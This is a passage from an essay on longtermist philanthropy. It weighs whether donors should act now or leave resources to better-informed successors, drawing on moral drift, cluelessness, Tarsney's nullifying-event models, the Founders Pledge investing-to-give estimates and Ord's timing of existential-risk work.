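Simple subjectivism also weakens the argument that our time is unlikely to be special. MacAskill notes that if what matters is one person's peculiar values, the present may be the only time when anyone holds them, so it is unsurprising that the present matters most by that person's standard. He himself leans towards realism or a more sophisticated subjectivism.

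### Progress or only change?

A realist still needs evidence that values move towards the truth. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine that evidence in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might affect the long-term future. They accept that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries, but doubt that this trend is strong evidence about the future.

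One problem is that we judge the past by values the past produced. If a society's values changed at random, they would move like a walker who picks the direction of each step by chance. Her recent positions will usually be closer to where she now stands than her older ones, so her route will seem to have led towards her present position. If she keeps walking, she will usually drift away from that position as fast as she seemed to approach it. Judging by their current values, people in such a society would see moral progress in their past and, if they could look ahead, moral decline in their future.

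The actual changes in values may not have been random, but they could have had causes other than moral insight. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest three. Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, and might be less dominant if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. These values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they could fade when the economy changes again. Or countries may have adopted similar values because sharing them made trade easier and war less likely. None of these causes would give us reason to expect values to keep improving.

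The record also looks more mixed from some moral viewpoints. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of wellbeing, could regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that even a utilitarian could dispute cases like these. Still, anyone who thinks animals matter has to weigh factory farming against the abolition of slavery when judging whether humanity has improved.

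Even if past moral progress was real, what caused it may not produce further progress. Excluded groups won better treatment largely by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do any of these things. Many of the questions that matter most for the distant future concern beings that cannot speak for themselves, such as digital minds designed never to complain.

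Realists can reply that later people had reasons for adopting new values. Opponents of slavery, for example, gave arguments that applied even to people they had never met and from whom they had nothing to gain. Many of the changes also moved towards counting more people as equals, and random changes would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. But I find no such pattern in the treatment of animals, and growing wealth might explain a common direction as easily as better arguments would.

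### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. He thinks modern values are drifting and the societies holding them may decline as a result. He starts from the theory of cultural evolution, which *Abstraction Worsens Drift* contrasts with economists' usual picture of people choosing what is best for them. In this theory, people copy values and habits from others according to a few simple biases, and natural selection then favours some individuals and communities over others. A custom can therefore last even if nobody understands why it works.

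In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares this process to keeping a car on the road. A driver can handle bends if she sees them early and steers quickly enough. A culture stays on course if there are enough different cultures, if the failing ones disappear fast enough, and if neither the environment nor the culture changes too quickly. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, war and disease soon removed any that went off course. Hanson thinks a single worldwide elite culture has since absorbed most of them. Cultures now rarely die, activists push for rapid change, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

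He thinks technologies and business practices still improve quickly, because one firm can try a new one while others watch. He worries about norms that a whole society shares, which no individual can easily vary. Some of these may drift at random, and others may return to what comes naturally. In *Staying Like Foragers* he suggests that wealth, health and peace have let people go back to the attitudes of the foragers who lived before farming. He expects this to bring more leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and fertility.

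Falling fertility is his best evidence. If it continues, he expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink, while small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim take over within a few centuries. These groups have been doubling every twenty years, and at that rate they would grow about 33,000-fold in three hundred years. A donor who left money to "the people of 2400" might then be leaving it to people whose values had spread through large families, whether or not those values were right.

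A value can help a group survive without being correct. Conquest and slavery, for example, served some societies well for centuries. Hanson replies that a lineage with maladaptive values disappears and can then achieve nothing else it wanted. This gives a donor good reason to care whether anyone who shares her aims will still be there to receive the money, which is the S in the formula. But it is not evidence that the peasant cultures of 1700 understood morality better than we do. Surviving famine and war did not show that their moral beliefs were true either. Hanson considers a return of poverty, war and disease a severe harm, even though it might restore the selection he thinks we need, so he too judges cultures by more than whether they survive.

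Some subjectivists could welcome the drift back to forager attitudes. If people choose more leisure and less domination once they are rich and safe, these preferences may be closer to the values they would choose on reflection than the ones hunger forced on their ancestors.

Hanson develops these ideas further in *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, a post from the autumn of 2026 that opens with a thought experiment in which a large group of elites from 1700 receive today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge. If they soon came to share our morals, our apparent moral advantage over them would owe a good deal to circumstances. A moral realist could still call the change learning if new facts caused it, but if comfort did, she would have less reason to expect the next four centuries to bring moral knowledge as well as wealth.

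### Would people agree if they thought hard enough?

Parfit hoped that people might eventually agree about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely, whichever theory of morality is true.

People who agree on what to do now may still want very different long-term futures. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so wanting them doesn't show that people share the same ultimate goals. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support a cure for malaria. Once the diseases are gone, the first may want to fill the future with uniform bliss, in which the second sees little value.

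If moral realism is true, more people may discover the correct view, but it could seem so strange that few would want to follow it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right necessarily gives a person some motive to do it. If it doesn't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. Even if it does, they may avoid learning truths that would demand a lot of them, as some people dislike hearing how much they ought to give to charity.

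If subjectivism is true, people have less trouble wanting what is right by their own standard, but less reason to converge on the same values. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect in different ways, one giving more weight to simple principles and the other to her first intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why shared human preferences would settle so many details.

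Advice from advanced AI might not help much, even though the authors expect such AI to reason about ethics better than people can and to clear up many factual disputes. People might ask it only how to get what they already want, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wants the greatest possible total happiness. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such bargains work less well between groups that each want to use all the available resources in their own way, and threats could ruin the bargains.

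This pessimism weakens the moral half of the objection less than it first appears to. Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would do so. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at only 5–10% of what it might be. But a donor deciding whether to wait needs her heirs only to choose better than she would, which they can do while falling far short of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about what caused past progress are more damaging, because they bear directly on whether her heirs will choose better than she would.

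### What the moral half has to assume

The donor first needs a standard by which her present values could be mistaken. Realism provides one, and so does a subjectivism that defers to reflection. She does not need to be certain of either. Suppose she divides her belief between realism and simple subjectivism, uses the figures in the table, and gives a unit of good equal weight on both views. Letting her heirs choose freely is then better than binding them only if she thinks realism is more than about 63% likely. The equal weighting is doubtful, since there is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories. If she gave a unit of good half as much weight under simple subjectivism, the threshold would fall to about 45%.

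She also has to believe that influences that tend to bring values closer to her standard, such as argument or wider experience, will continue to change people's values, and will change them more than fashion, birth rates or economic convenience do. The history of the last four centuries is consistent with that belief but does not prove it. The new fields of moral philosophy that MacAskill mentions, such as population ethics, are better evidence than popular attitudes, because people in those fields try to find mistakes in one another's arguments. A donor who can choose her heirs might also escape some of the drift in the wider culture by choosing people who test arguments in this way.

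Finally, the heirs must want to use what they have learned, and greater wealth and knowledge will not by themselves make them want to. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish someone who wants to do whatever is best, and would change course if she found she was wrong, from someone who wants to help the poor or protect nature and would keep doing so regardless. A donor who doubts her own values should look for heirs of the first kind. Such heirs may be rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn at a 5% return.

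If such people turn out to be common, one more fund will add little, because they will already be using their own, much larger resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill advise acting mainly on the assumption that many different kinds of beings would converge on good values, since the future is worth far more if they would. On that assumption, later people will most need an early donor to help civilisation survive long enough for them to exist, and she can do that only while the danger is still ahead.

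## How much leverage makes up for how much ignorance?

One reply to the epistemic immaturity objection is that early actors have enough extra leverage to make up for knowing less than their successors. Extra leverage here means that the same resources, spent on the right thing, do more good now than they would later. How much extra leverage early actors need depends mostly on what happens when they are wrong.

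MacAskill's example from the first section, with a 60% chance of choosing rightly now and an 80% chance later, also applies to one person who could learn more before she decides. The 0.2 units she should be willing to give up are then the value of information, which is her expected gain from learning more first.

If she leaves the decision to a successor, she can lose up to a quarter of the resources on the way and still do at least as well as by acting herself, since 80% of three quarters is 60%. If nothing gets lost, she should act herself only if her leverage is more than 1.33 times her successor's, which is a low threshold for a century that might be the hinge of history.

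### When mistakes do harm

The figure of 1.33 assumes that a wrong choice only wastes the resources. The table shows how it changes when mistakes do harm. The calculation is an illustration. Only the 60% and 80% come from MacAskill, and it assumes that the resources neither grow nor shrink before the successor gets them.

| Harm ratio (h) | Early actor's expected value (p = 0.6) | Successor's expected value (p = 0.8) | Leverage the early actor needs, compared with her successor's |
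|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 times |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No amount is enough |

When h is 1.5, the early actor has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1.5 units of harm, so her expected value is zero however much leverage she has. When h is 2, her expected value is −0.2, and ten times the leverage makes it −2. Leverage multiplies harm as well as good, so when her expected value is negative, more leverage gives her a stronger reason to hold back.

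The general condition comes from the bracket in the formula, p − (1 − p)h. Acting is better than doing nothing only if p is greater than (1 − p)h, which we can rearrange as

p > h / (1 + h)

With h at 1 she has to be right more than half the time, with h at 2 more than two thirds, and with h at 9 more than nine tenths. In general, the odds that she is right must exceed the harm ratio. Most attempts to influence the distant future probably have no lasting effect, but that does not change the condition. If an act has two chances in a million of helping and one chance in a million of doing equal harm, it is still better than doing nothing.

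Just above the break-even point, a small change in p greatly changes the leverage needed. If h is 1 and the successor has an 80% chance of being right, an early actor with a 60% chance needs three times the successor's leverage, one with a 55% chance needs six times, and one with a 51% chance needs thirty times. Nobody can tell 51% from 60% when an act's effects will take centuries to appear. If mistakes only waste resources, the same fall from 60% to 51% raises the leverage needed from 1.33 times the successor's to just 1.57 times. The leverage reply is therefore much stronger when the worst an act can do is fail than when it can backfire.

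Searching for dangerous asteroids is unlikely to do much harm, even if it turns out to be useless. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill treat it as a relatively robust example of reducing the risk of extinction. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. If none of them was going to hit Earth, the world has lost little except the money.

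Other attempts to prevent a catastrophe may be less safe than they look. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that a nuclear war which nearly destroyed civilisation might improve humanity's chances of surviving the next two hundred years, by delaying even more destructive technologies and teaching the survivors to be careful. He uses the example to show that we have very little idea which present acts would make a flourishing society more likely in a million years, not to recommend war. Answering a reader, he added that if such a war had a 51% chance of being better in the long run, a longtermist might have to advocate it. Enormous leverage makes this problem worse, because an advantage of one percentage point, which nobody could have measured, then looks like an overwhelming reason.

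Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that the work they favour, such as research on making AI safe, is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. If they are right, p is above one half, which is enough as long as h is no more than 1. But p could still be 51%, in which case an early actor needs thirty times her successor's leverage, or 90%, in which case she needs less than her successor has.

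### When nobody can estimate the odds

These sums all need a figure for p, and there may be no reasonable way to choose one. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act does more good than harm in the long run. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) tells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau, who told his successor that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, everyone whose earlier choices led to that rescue, including Kühberger's parents when they conceived him, helped to bring about the Nazi state. An act as ordinary as a shopping trip may also change who is born centuries later.

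Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect an act's unforeseeable effects to be good than bad. For example, a boy saved from drowning might grow up to be a tyrant, but he is just as likely to stop one. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the rescuer can decide based on the effect he can foresee, saving the boy's life.

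In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect people from malaria. Saving lives may increase the future population, but there is also some reason to think the population will shrink as a result. A larger population may be good or bad. Private money for bednets may also have political effects that are hard to measure in the countries that receive it. We can't assume that such effects cancel out, because the reasons on one side do not mirror those on the other.

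One response is to make the best estimate we can and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Greaves calls this the "sceptical response". *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) quotes her as saying that it may be correct but that alternatives are worth exploring. Mogensen calls it the "Naïve Response", because he thinks our evidence is often too poor to justify any precise probability.

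The title of Lewis's essay suggests another way to see the problem. Our credences (degrees of belief) may be precise but fragile, so that a little more evidence could move them a long way. An early actor can then still calculate expected values, and these may favour waiting. Suppose she puts p at 60% but thinks further study would move it to 90% or 30%, with equal probability. With h at 1, acting at once is worth 0.2. Studying first, and acting only if p rises to 90%, is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4.

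Mogensen considers someone whose beliefs are less definite than that. Philosophers represent her beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen thinks plausible, she may choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that, because the charities' indirect effects are so important and so hard to judge, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity to the other.

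Suppose we apply the rule to an early actor who can say only that her chance of choosing rightly is between 40% and 70%, and that her successor's is 20 percentage points higher whatever hers is. If h is 1 and leverage is equal, her own act is worth between −0.2 and 0.4, and her successor's between 0.2 and 0.8. Waiting is better by 0.4 at every point in the range, so she should wait even though she can't estimate either chance precisely.

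If she has three times her successor's leverage, her act is worth between −0.6 and 1.2. Waiting is better at the low end of that range and acting at the high end, so the rule permits both. No amount of leverage would make the rule require her to act, because at the low end she expects to do harm. If her probabilities ran from 55% to 70% instead, any leverage above five times her successor's would make acting better across the whole range. For someone with indefinite beliefs, the leverage reply works only if even her most pessimistic probability is above the break-even point.

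The result therefore depends heavily on where the range starts. If it starts at 51%, she needs 21 times her successor's leverage before the rule requires her to act, but if it starts at 49%, no amount of leverage is enough. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a similar objection to the maximality rule. There is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, so a slight and arbitrary change in the set of probabilities should not turn complete indecision into a definite preference.

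Mogensen acknowledges another weakness of the maximality rule. It can permit an option that is not best on any of the probabilities. Suppose the early actor with triple leverage and a range of 40% to 70% could spend half her money now and save the rest, at a small extra cost for running two plans. Whatever her chance of choosing rightly, either spending it all or saving it all would be better than splitting it, yet the maximality rule permits the split. The stricter "liberal rule", which Mogensen also discusses, would rule it out, because it permits only options that are best on at least one of the probabilities. But many people would see it as an advantage that the maximality rule lets a donor hedge when she can't tell which plan is better.

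### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a set of probabilities covers only the possibilities someone has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would probably not have considered the benefits of science, or the value of bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We have good reason to think we too are overlooking something important, although we can't say what. Greaves and MacAskill call this conscious unawareness.

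They do not think that overlooking possibilities requires a different theory of decision. They argue that it is like lacking any other information. It may make a choice turn out badly, but the choice can still have been reasonable at the time. A person can also assign a probability to a catch-all possibility that covers everything she has not thought of. Even if the best options have never occurred to her, she can still judge the ones that have.

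The catch-all is hard to use, though, because she also has to estimate how her act would turn out, on average, if one of these unknown possibilities were true. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 50%, and is otherwise 80% likely to be right, with h at 1. The possibilities she has thought of then contribute half of 0.6, or 0.3. If she can assume that the others average out to zero, the total is 0.3. If she can say only that they average somewhere between one unit of harm and one unit of good, the total could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

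*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty, because he leaves out crucial considerations that nobody has yet discovered. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni defends the underlying view that it can be rational to have no determinate degree of belief. If our estimates of long-term effects ought to be severely indeterminate, we may have no reason to call most attempts to improve the far future good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation.

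A small improvement would make an exactly neutral act worth doing, but it may not be enough when the act's value is indeterminate. If the value lies anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, an extra 0.05 only moves the range to between −0.15 and 0.85, which still includes negative values. A deeply uncertain early actor therefore can't settle whether to act by finding a slightly better opportunity.

### Does cluelessness count against waiting too?

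Saving the money leaves her with the same uncertainty. A large fund lends to businesses, affects which technologies they develop, and may one day pay for something terrible. If she can't tell whether a gift to charity will do more good than harm over a million years, it is hard to see how she could tell whether leaving the money to unknown trustees will. The epistemic immaturity objection therefore works only if we know too little to act well but enough to judge that our successors would act better.

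Greaves and MacAskill argue that someone who doubts every direct way of influencing the far future can still fund research or invest. Suppose that, on present evidence, none of these ways is expected to do more good than the best ways of helping people in the near future, but that with more information at least one probably would be. A society could fund research into which ones work, or set up a sovereign wealth fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity arises. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suggest that donors use a foundation or a similar fund in the same way. To show that nothing useful can be done for the far future, a critic would have to show that every option today has a negligible expected effect on it, that better options will almost certainly never appear, and that research would not find any.

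This is a good reply to someone who thinks today's opportunities are poor, although it concedes much of the objection, which recommends saving. It is less effective against someone who is deeply clueless. She claims that we can't tell whether our effects on the far future are good, not that they are negligible. To accept the reply, she has to believe that later people will usually use better information to make better choices, which is itself a prediction about the long run.

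Still, it is an easier prediction than most. To choose a particular project, she has to know which of its many long-term effects will outweigh the rest, whereas to save, she has to think that better-informed people with aims like hers, who can also decline to act, will usually choose at least as well as she would. As in the earlier example, waiting could be the better option throughout her range of probabilities, even if she had no idea which was right. But if the range included a serious chance that her successors would use the money to do harm, waiting would no longer be better throughout the range.

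Greaves and MacAskill consider the risk that a future government would misuse such a fund. They say that even a 90% chance of misuse over the next century amounts to only about 2% a year. By comparison, shares and housing returned around 7% a year between 1870 and 2015, although Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future. They also think 2% a year is too pessimistic, because at that rate the Texas Permanent School Fund, founded in 1854, would have had only a one in thirty chance of surviving until now.

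To apply the formula to these figures, we assume that a misused fund does neither good nor harm. At 7% a year, resources grow about 870-fold in a century, and a 10% chance that they stay in the right hands reduces S × G to 87. At 3% a year, S × G is about 2. If we instead measure the fund by its share of the world economy, and returns exceed growth by one percentage point a year, S × G is only about 0.27. A successor who did three times as much good with each unit, as in the table above for h = 1, would still do less than the early actor could. The Texas fund's survival is only partly reassuring about S, because an institution can outlive its founder's aims.

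### Could later events cancel an early effect?

Someone who correctly identifies a good thing to do may still fail to improve the distant future, because later events may undo her work or make it unnecessary. To model this, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) a philanthropist with $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. He estimates that the health programmes would provide the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life, and asks when spending on survival would do more good.

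The second gift makes it more likely that humanity is still here in a thousand years, in the hope that it will then last much longer. Tarsney calls events that would cancel the difference the gift makes "exogenous nullifying events". A negative one destroys the civilisation that the gift helped to save. A positive one produces a civilisation even if humanity has died out, perhaps because another intelligent species evolves. After the first event of either kind, it no longer matters whether she made the gift. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so they act like a discount rate on the far future.

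Tarsney mostly chooses figures that are unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on survival, it would raise its chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity never settles other stars, and each year of its survival is worth six billion years of healthy life, or 600,000 times what the health programmes achieve. Multiplying this by the spending's tiny effect on survival gives a yearly benefit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ of the health programmes' value, which lasts on average about 1/r years. Spending on survival is therefore better only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the yearly chance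 that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth may already exceed that limit.

In Tarsney's cubic growth model, people begin to settle other stars in 3022 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a lasting effect becomes much more valuable. The threshold for r rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. The table gives his estimates of how much good the $1 million would do if spent on survival, as a multiple of the good done by the health programmes.

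| Cancelling events per year (r) | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Schwitzgebel thinks future generations may face a 1% or greater risk of extinction every century, so humanity will almost certainly not last a million years. A risk of 1% a century is about one in 10,000 a year. If extinction were the only cancelling event, spending on survival would still narrowly win in the cubic growth model at that risk, but it would lose by a factor of about 8,000 in the steady state model.

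Less severe assumptions change these results a great deal. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation in the solar system had a hundred times the value of today's, even the steady state model would favour spending on survival as long as r was below 0.006 a year. Uncertainty about the models also strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, only one in a thousand that r will be a millionth or less. The average value of spending on survival is still at least 47 times that of the health programmes.

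That average depends almost entirely on very unlikely outcomes. Tarsney worries that the advantage of long-term projects may come from assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He thinks the case for longtermism still holds if we are willing to follow expected value in such cases, but he is not sure we should. His figure for the effect on survival also subtracts the chance of doing harm from the chance of doing good. A gift with a 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving humanity and a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of dooming it has a net effect of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If we had those two chances backwards, the huge numbers in the table would measure expected harm.

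Tarsney compares long-term projects with short-term ones, and the cancelling events he describes are not in themselves a reason to wait. If an early reform and a later one would each last a century on average, and every year under either is worth the same, they do equal good. Waiting has an advantage if most of the value comes later, for example because the population will be much larger two centuries from now. If cancelling events occur at a rate (r) of 1% a year, an early reform has about a 14% chance of lasting until then, so the early actor would need more than seven times the later actor's leverage to have the same effect on that period. At a rate of 0.0135% a year, she would need only 1.03 times as much.

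Tarsney suspects that r, the rate at which later events cancel an act's effects, is higher for reforming institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later people can more easily undo reforms or achieve them without our help. If he is right, an early actor's leverage is more likely to last if she works to prevent extinction, provided she can tell which acts make it less likely.

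What she achieves might also outlast its value. Tarsney considers whether a civilisation might survive for a very long time but drift between good and bad institutions or moral norms. Saving it might then have an expected value close to zero. He doubts this is likely, since the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly, but thinks the worry deserves further study.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discounts future effects because we can't predict such changes. It assumes that we live in an "epistemic regime" in which long-run trends are still a useful guide, and weights a policy's effects in each year by the chance that the regime has lasted until then. If the regime had a 2% chance of ending each year, effects a century away would get about 13% of their full weight. It also assumes that the policy makes no difference to welfare once the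 regime has ended. That assumption suits direct work better than it suits a fund, whose trustees could study the new conditions before spending anything.

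## Does early research close the gap, or only time?

An early actor who knows too little can act on what she knows, leave her money to people who will know more, or spend some of it on research. If research raises p, her chance of choosing rightly, it removes at least part of her disadvantage. How much it removes depends on whether the knowledge she lacks will arrive anyway, will be found only if someone works for it, or can't be learned until later events occur.

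### Learning that comes free

*The case for investing to give later* (2020) separates two kinds of learning. Exogenous learning happens whatever a donor does, as when scientists make a discovery or another charity tries a new approach. Endogenous learning is what the donor brings about by funding research or trying something out. Only exogenous learning is a reason to wait, because it continues while the donor holds on to her money, whereas endogenous learning won't happen until she spends it.

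An experiment that takes ten years requires both research and time. *The case for investing to give later* counts those ten years as exogenous learning, but somebody still has to start the experiment.

Founders Pledge, which advises its members on giving, used this distinction to estimate how much a donor gains by waiting. In its *Investing to give report* (2020), a fictional member called Mary has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give it away now, or invest it in the stock market for ten years and then give it to the best project Founders Pledge can find. The estimate multiplies three factors: how much the money grows, how likely it is to reach good projects, and how much better the best projects are after ten years. These correspond roughly to G, S and the change in influentialness in the formula from the first section.

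The result was a 70% chance that Mary would do more good by investing, and nine times as much good on average, with a 90% range from 0.1 to nearly 40 times. Most of the average comes from a few very good outcomes. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve stretched out to the right) fitted to that range has a middle value of only about 2, but an average of about 10. Founders Pledge also expected money in a stock index fund to double over a decade, before inflation. Investment returns therefore explain most of the 70%, while the high average depends on the chance of learning something very important.

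That chance came from a survey of experts, most of whom thought exogenous learning would do more than anything else to improve the opportunities Founders Pledge could find. Many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement, but they did not all agree, and Founders Pledge acknowledged important limitations in the survey. It also thought the best opportunities might get worse because other donors would fund them first.

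The average gain from waiting was only 2.1 times for gifts that help people alive today, and 4.2 times for gifts that reduce animal suffering. Founders Pledge thinks the figure for people alive today is lower because research on helping them is older, better funded and easier to do well. By this reasoning, waiting is most attractive in the least-studied fields, but those may also be the fields where a donor's money would buy the most learning.

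The estimates do not compare waiting with research, because they leave out "investment-like" gifts, which increase the resources available later. *The case for investing to give later* counts research that improves a donor's later choices as investment-like. The ninefold figure is therefore an argument against direct work today, and a donor could accept it and still fund research.

An early version of the model assumed that exogenous learning would make giving 9.3% more effective each year, or about 2.4 times as effective after ten years. One reader of *The case for investing to give later* pointed out that this assumption was far larger than all the others. He suspected it came from technologies that get cheaper as people make more of them, and added that "Moore's Law didn't start until humanity built the first computers". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors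 on a chip. A long record of progress can look exogenous to someone deciding whether to wait, even though other people had to pay for it.

A reader of the Founders Pledge report thought its definitions of learning were too narrow, because they seem to cover only what humanity as a whole knows. A donor may know far less than the experts, and their progress doesn't narrow that gap. She may also need to learn about herself, including how good she is at reaching a particular goal, or what she would think about animal minds if she studied the evidence closely. Giving some money now could teach her some of this, and experts may be more willing to talk to someone who already funds their field. Likewise, a trustee in 2200 will inherit far more knowledge than we have, but only what she has studied will improve her choices.

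### How much research is worth

Suppose an early actor has a 60% chance of making the right choice and can raise it to 70% by paying for research first. The research is worth paying for as long as the rest of her budget then does at least as much good as the whole budget would have done without it. When the harm ratio, h, is 1, the bracket in the formula rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so she can spend up to half her budget on research. When h is 0, the bracket rises only from 0.6 to 0.7, so she can spend up to about a seventh of her budget.

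| Harm ratio (h) | Value per unit without research (p = 0.6) | Value per unit after research (p = 0.7) | Largest share of the budget worth spending on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Nearly all of it |

Research is therefore most valuable when mistakes do harm. If h is 1.5, gaining ten percentage points of knowledge makes acting worthwhile, but no amount of extra leverage could.

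These shares are upper limits that assume the research will succeed. If it has only an even chance of raising p to 70% and otherwise teaches her nothing, the limit falls to a third of the budget when h is 1 and to about 8% when h is 0. She also has to ask whether she could get the same knowledge free by waiting. If h is 1 and the research costs a fifth of her budget, she does 0.32 units of good for each unit she started with. If she could learn the same thing for nothing in ten years, she would do better to wait, as long as her leverage stayed the same and she could expect to keep more than 80% of her resources. In that case, paying for research makes sense mainly if the opportunity may not last.

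Her research may also help her successor. In the last section's example, the successor had an 80% chance of being right and the early actor needed three times his leverage when h was 1. If her research raises her own chance to 70% and he would have learned the same thing anyway, she needs only 1.5 times his leverage. If he builds on her work and reaches 90%, she needs twice his leverage, and his chance of being right is still 20 percentage points higher than hers. Research makes acting early more attractive in both cases, but in the second it also increases the good he could do with her money. She could therefore accept the whole argument for early research and still leave the direct work to him.

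Research can also benefit other donors with the same aims. If ten donors have one unit each and h is 1, a study costing one unit might raise everyone's p from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the study, the donors do 2 units of good in total. If one donor spends her unit on the study, the other nine do 3.6 units of good. But if we count only the good that each donor's own money does directly, she has achieved nothing, while the others have doubled their impact without paying for the study.

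A critic of *The case for investing to give later* complained that this way of counting amounts to working out how much free riding a donor can get away with. The essay does say that research looks better if it also helps others, and worse if someone else would have funded it anyway. But Founders Pledge's own researchers will produce some of the learning that makes waiting attractive for Mary, and someone has to pay them. If every donor followed the advice to wait for exogenous learning, less of it would happen.

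### What to do first

In a short essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) considers which kinds of work people should do early. He describes one effect that favours delay and four that favour an early start.

The reason to delay is nearsightedness, his term for our difficulty in seeing the shape of a threat far in the future. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most important danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that she should have worked on policy. Mainstream researchers might also have done the same work without her. In that last case, she may have been right about what mattered and still have achieved little, so knowing more about the danger would not have been enough. In the formula, her leverage, L, would be low even if p was high.

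Course setting means finding out whether a person or movement is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if not. Doing this early matters because every later year benefits. Suppose a movement plans to spend ten units a year for twenty years training the wrong kind of specialist. A study that reveals the mistake after two years saves 180 units, while one that takes fifteen years saves only 50.

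Self-improvement is also more valuable early, since a person who gets a degree at the start of her career has more years to use it. Ord counts political influence and better management as self-improvement, provided that they last and need little upkeep. He thinks reducing the risk of collapse is an especially important form of self-improvement for an organisation.

Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a few per cent a year could buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting people may do better, because some of them will recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, which would take about 25 years at 20% growth a year. He expects growth to level off once the most interested people have joined, and warns that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

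Ord's last effect is serial depth, which matters when work has to happen in stages. Adding more builders to a skyscraper doesn't let them start the second floor before the structure of the first is finished. Deep research may be similar, so leaving it all until the final years could waste much of the effort. Ord is least sure about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years, which would hardly justify starting decades early.

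Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with specific research done later, early growth or course setting could be worth more than a hundred times as much as early specific research. These are guesses, and he asks for quantitative models to improve on them.

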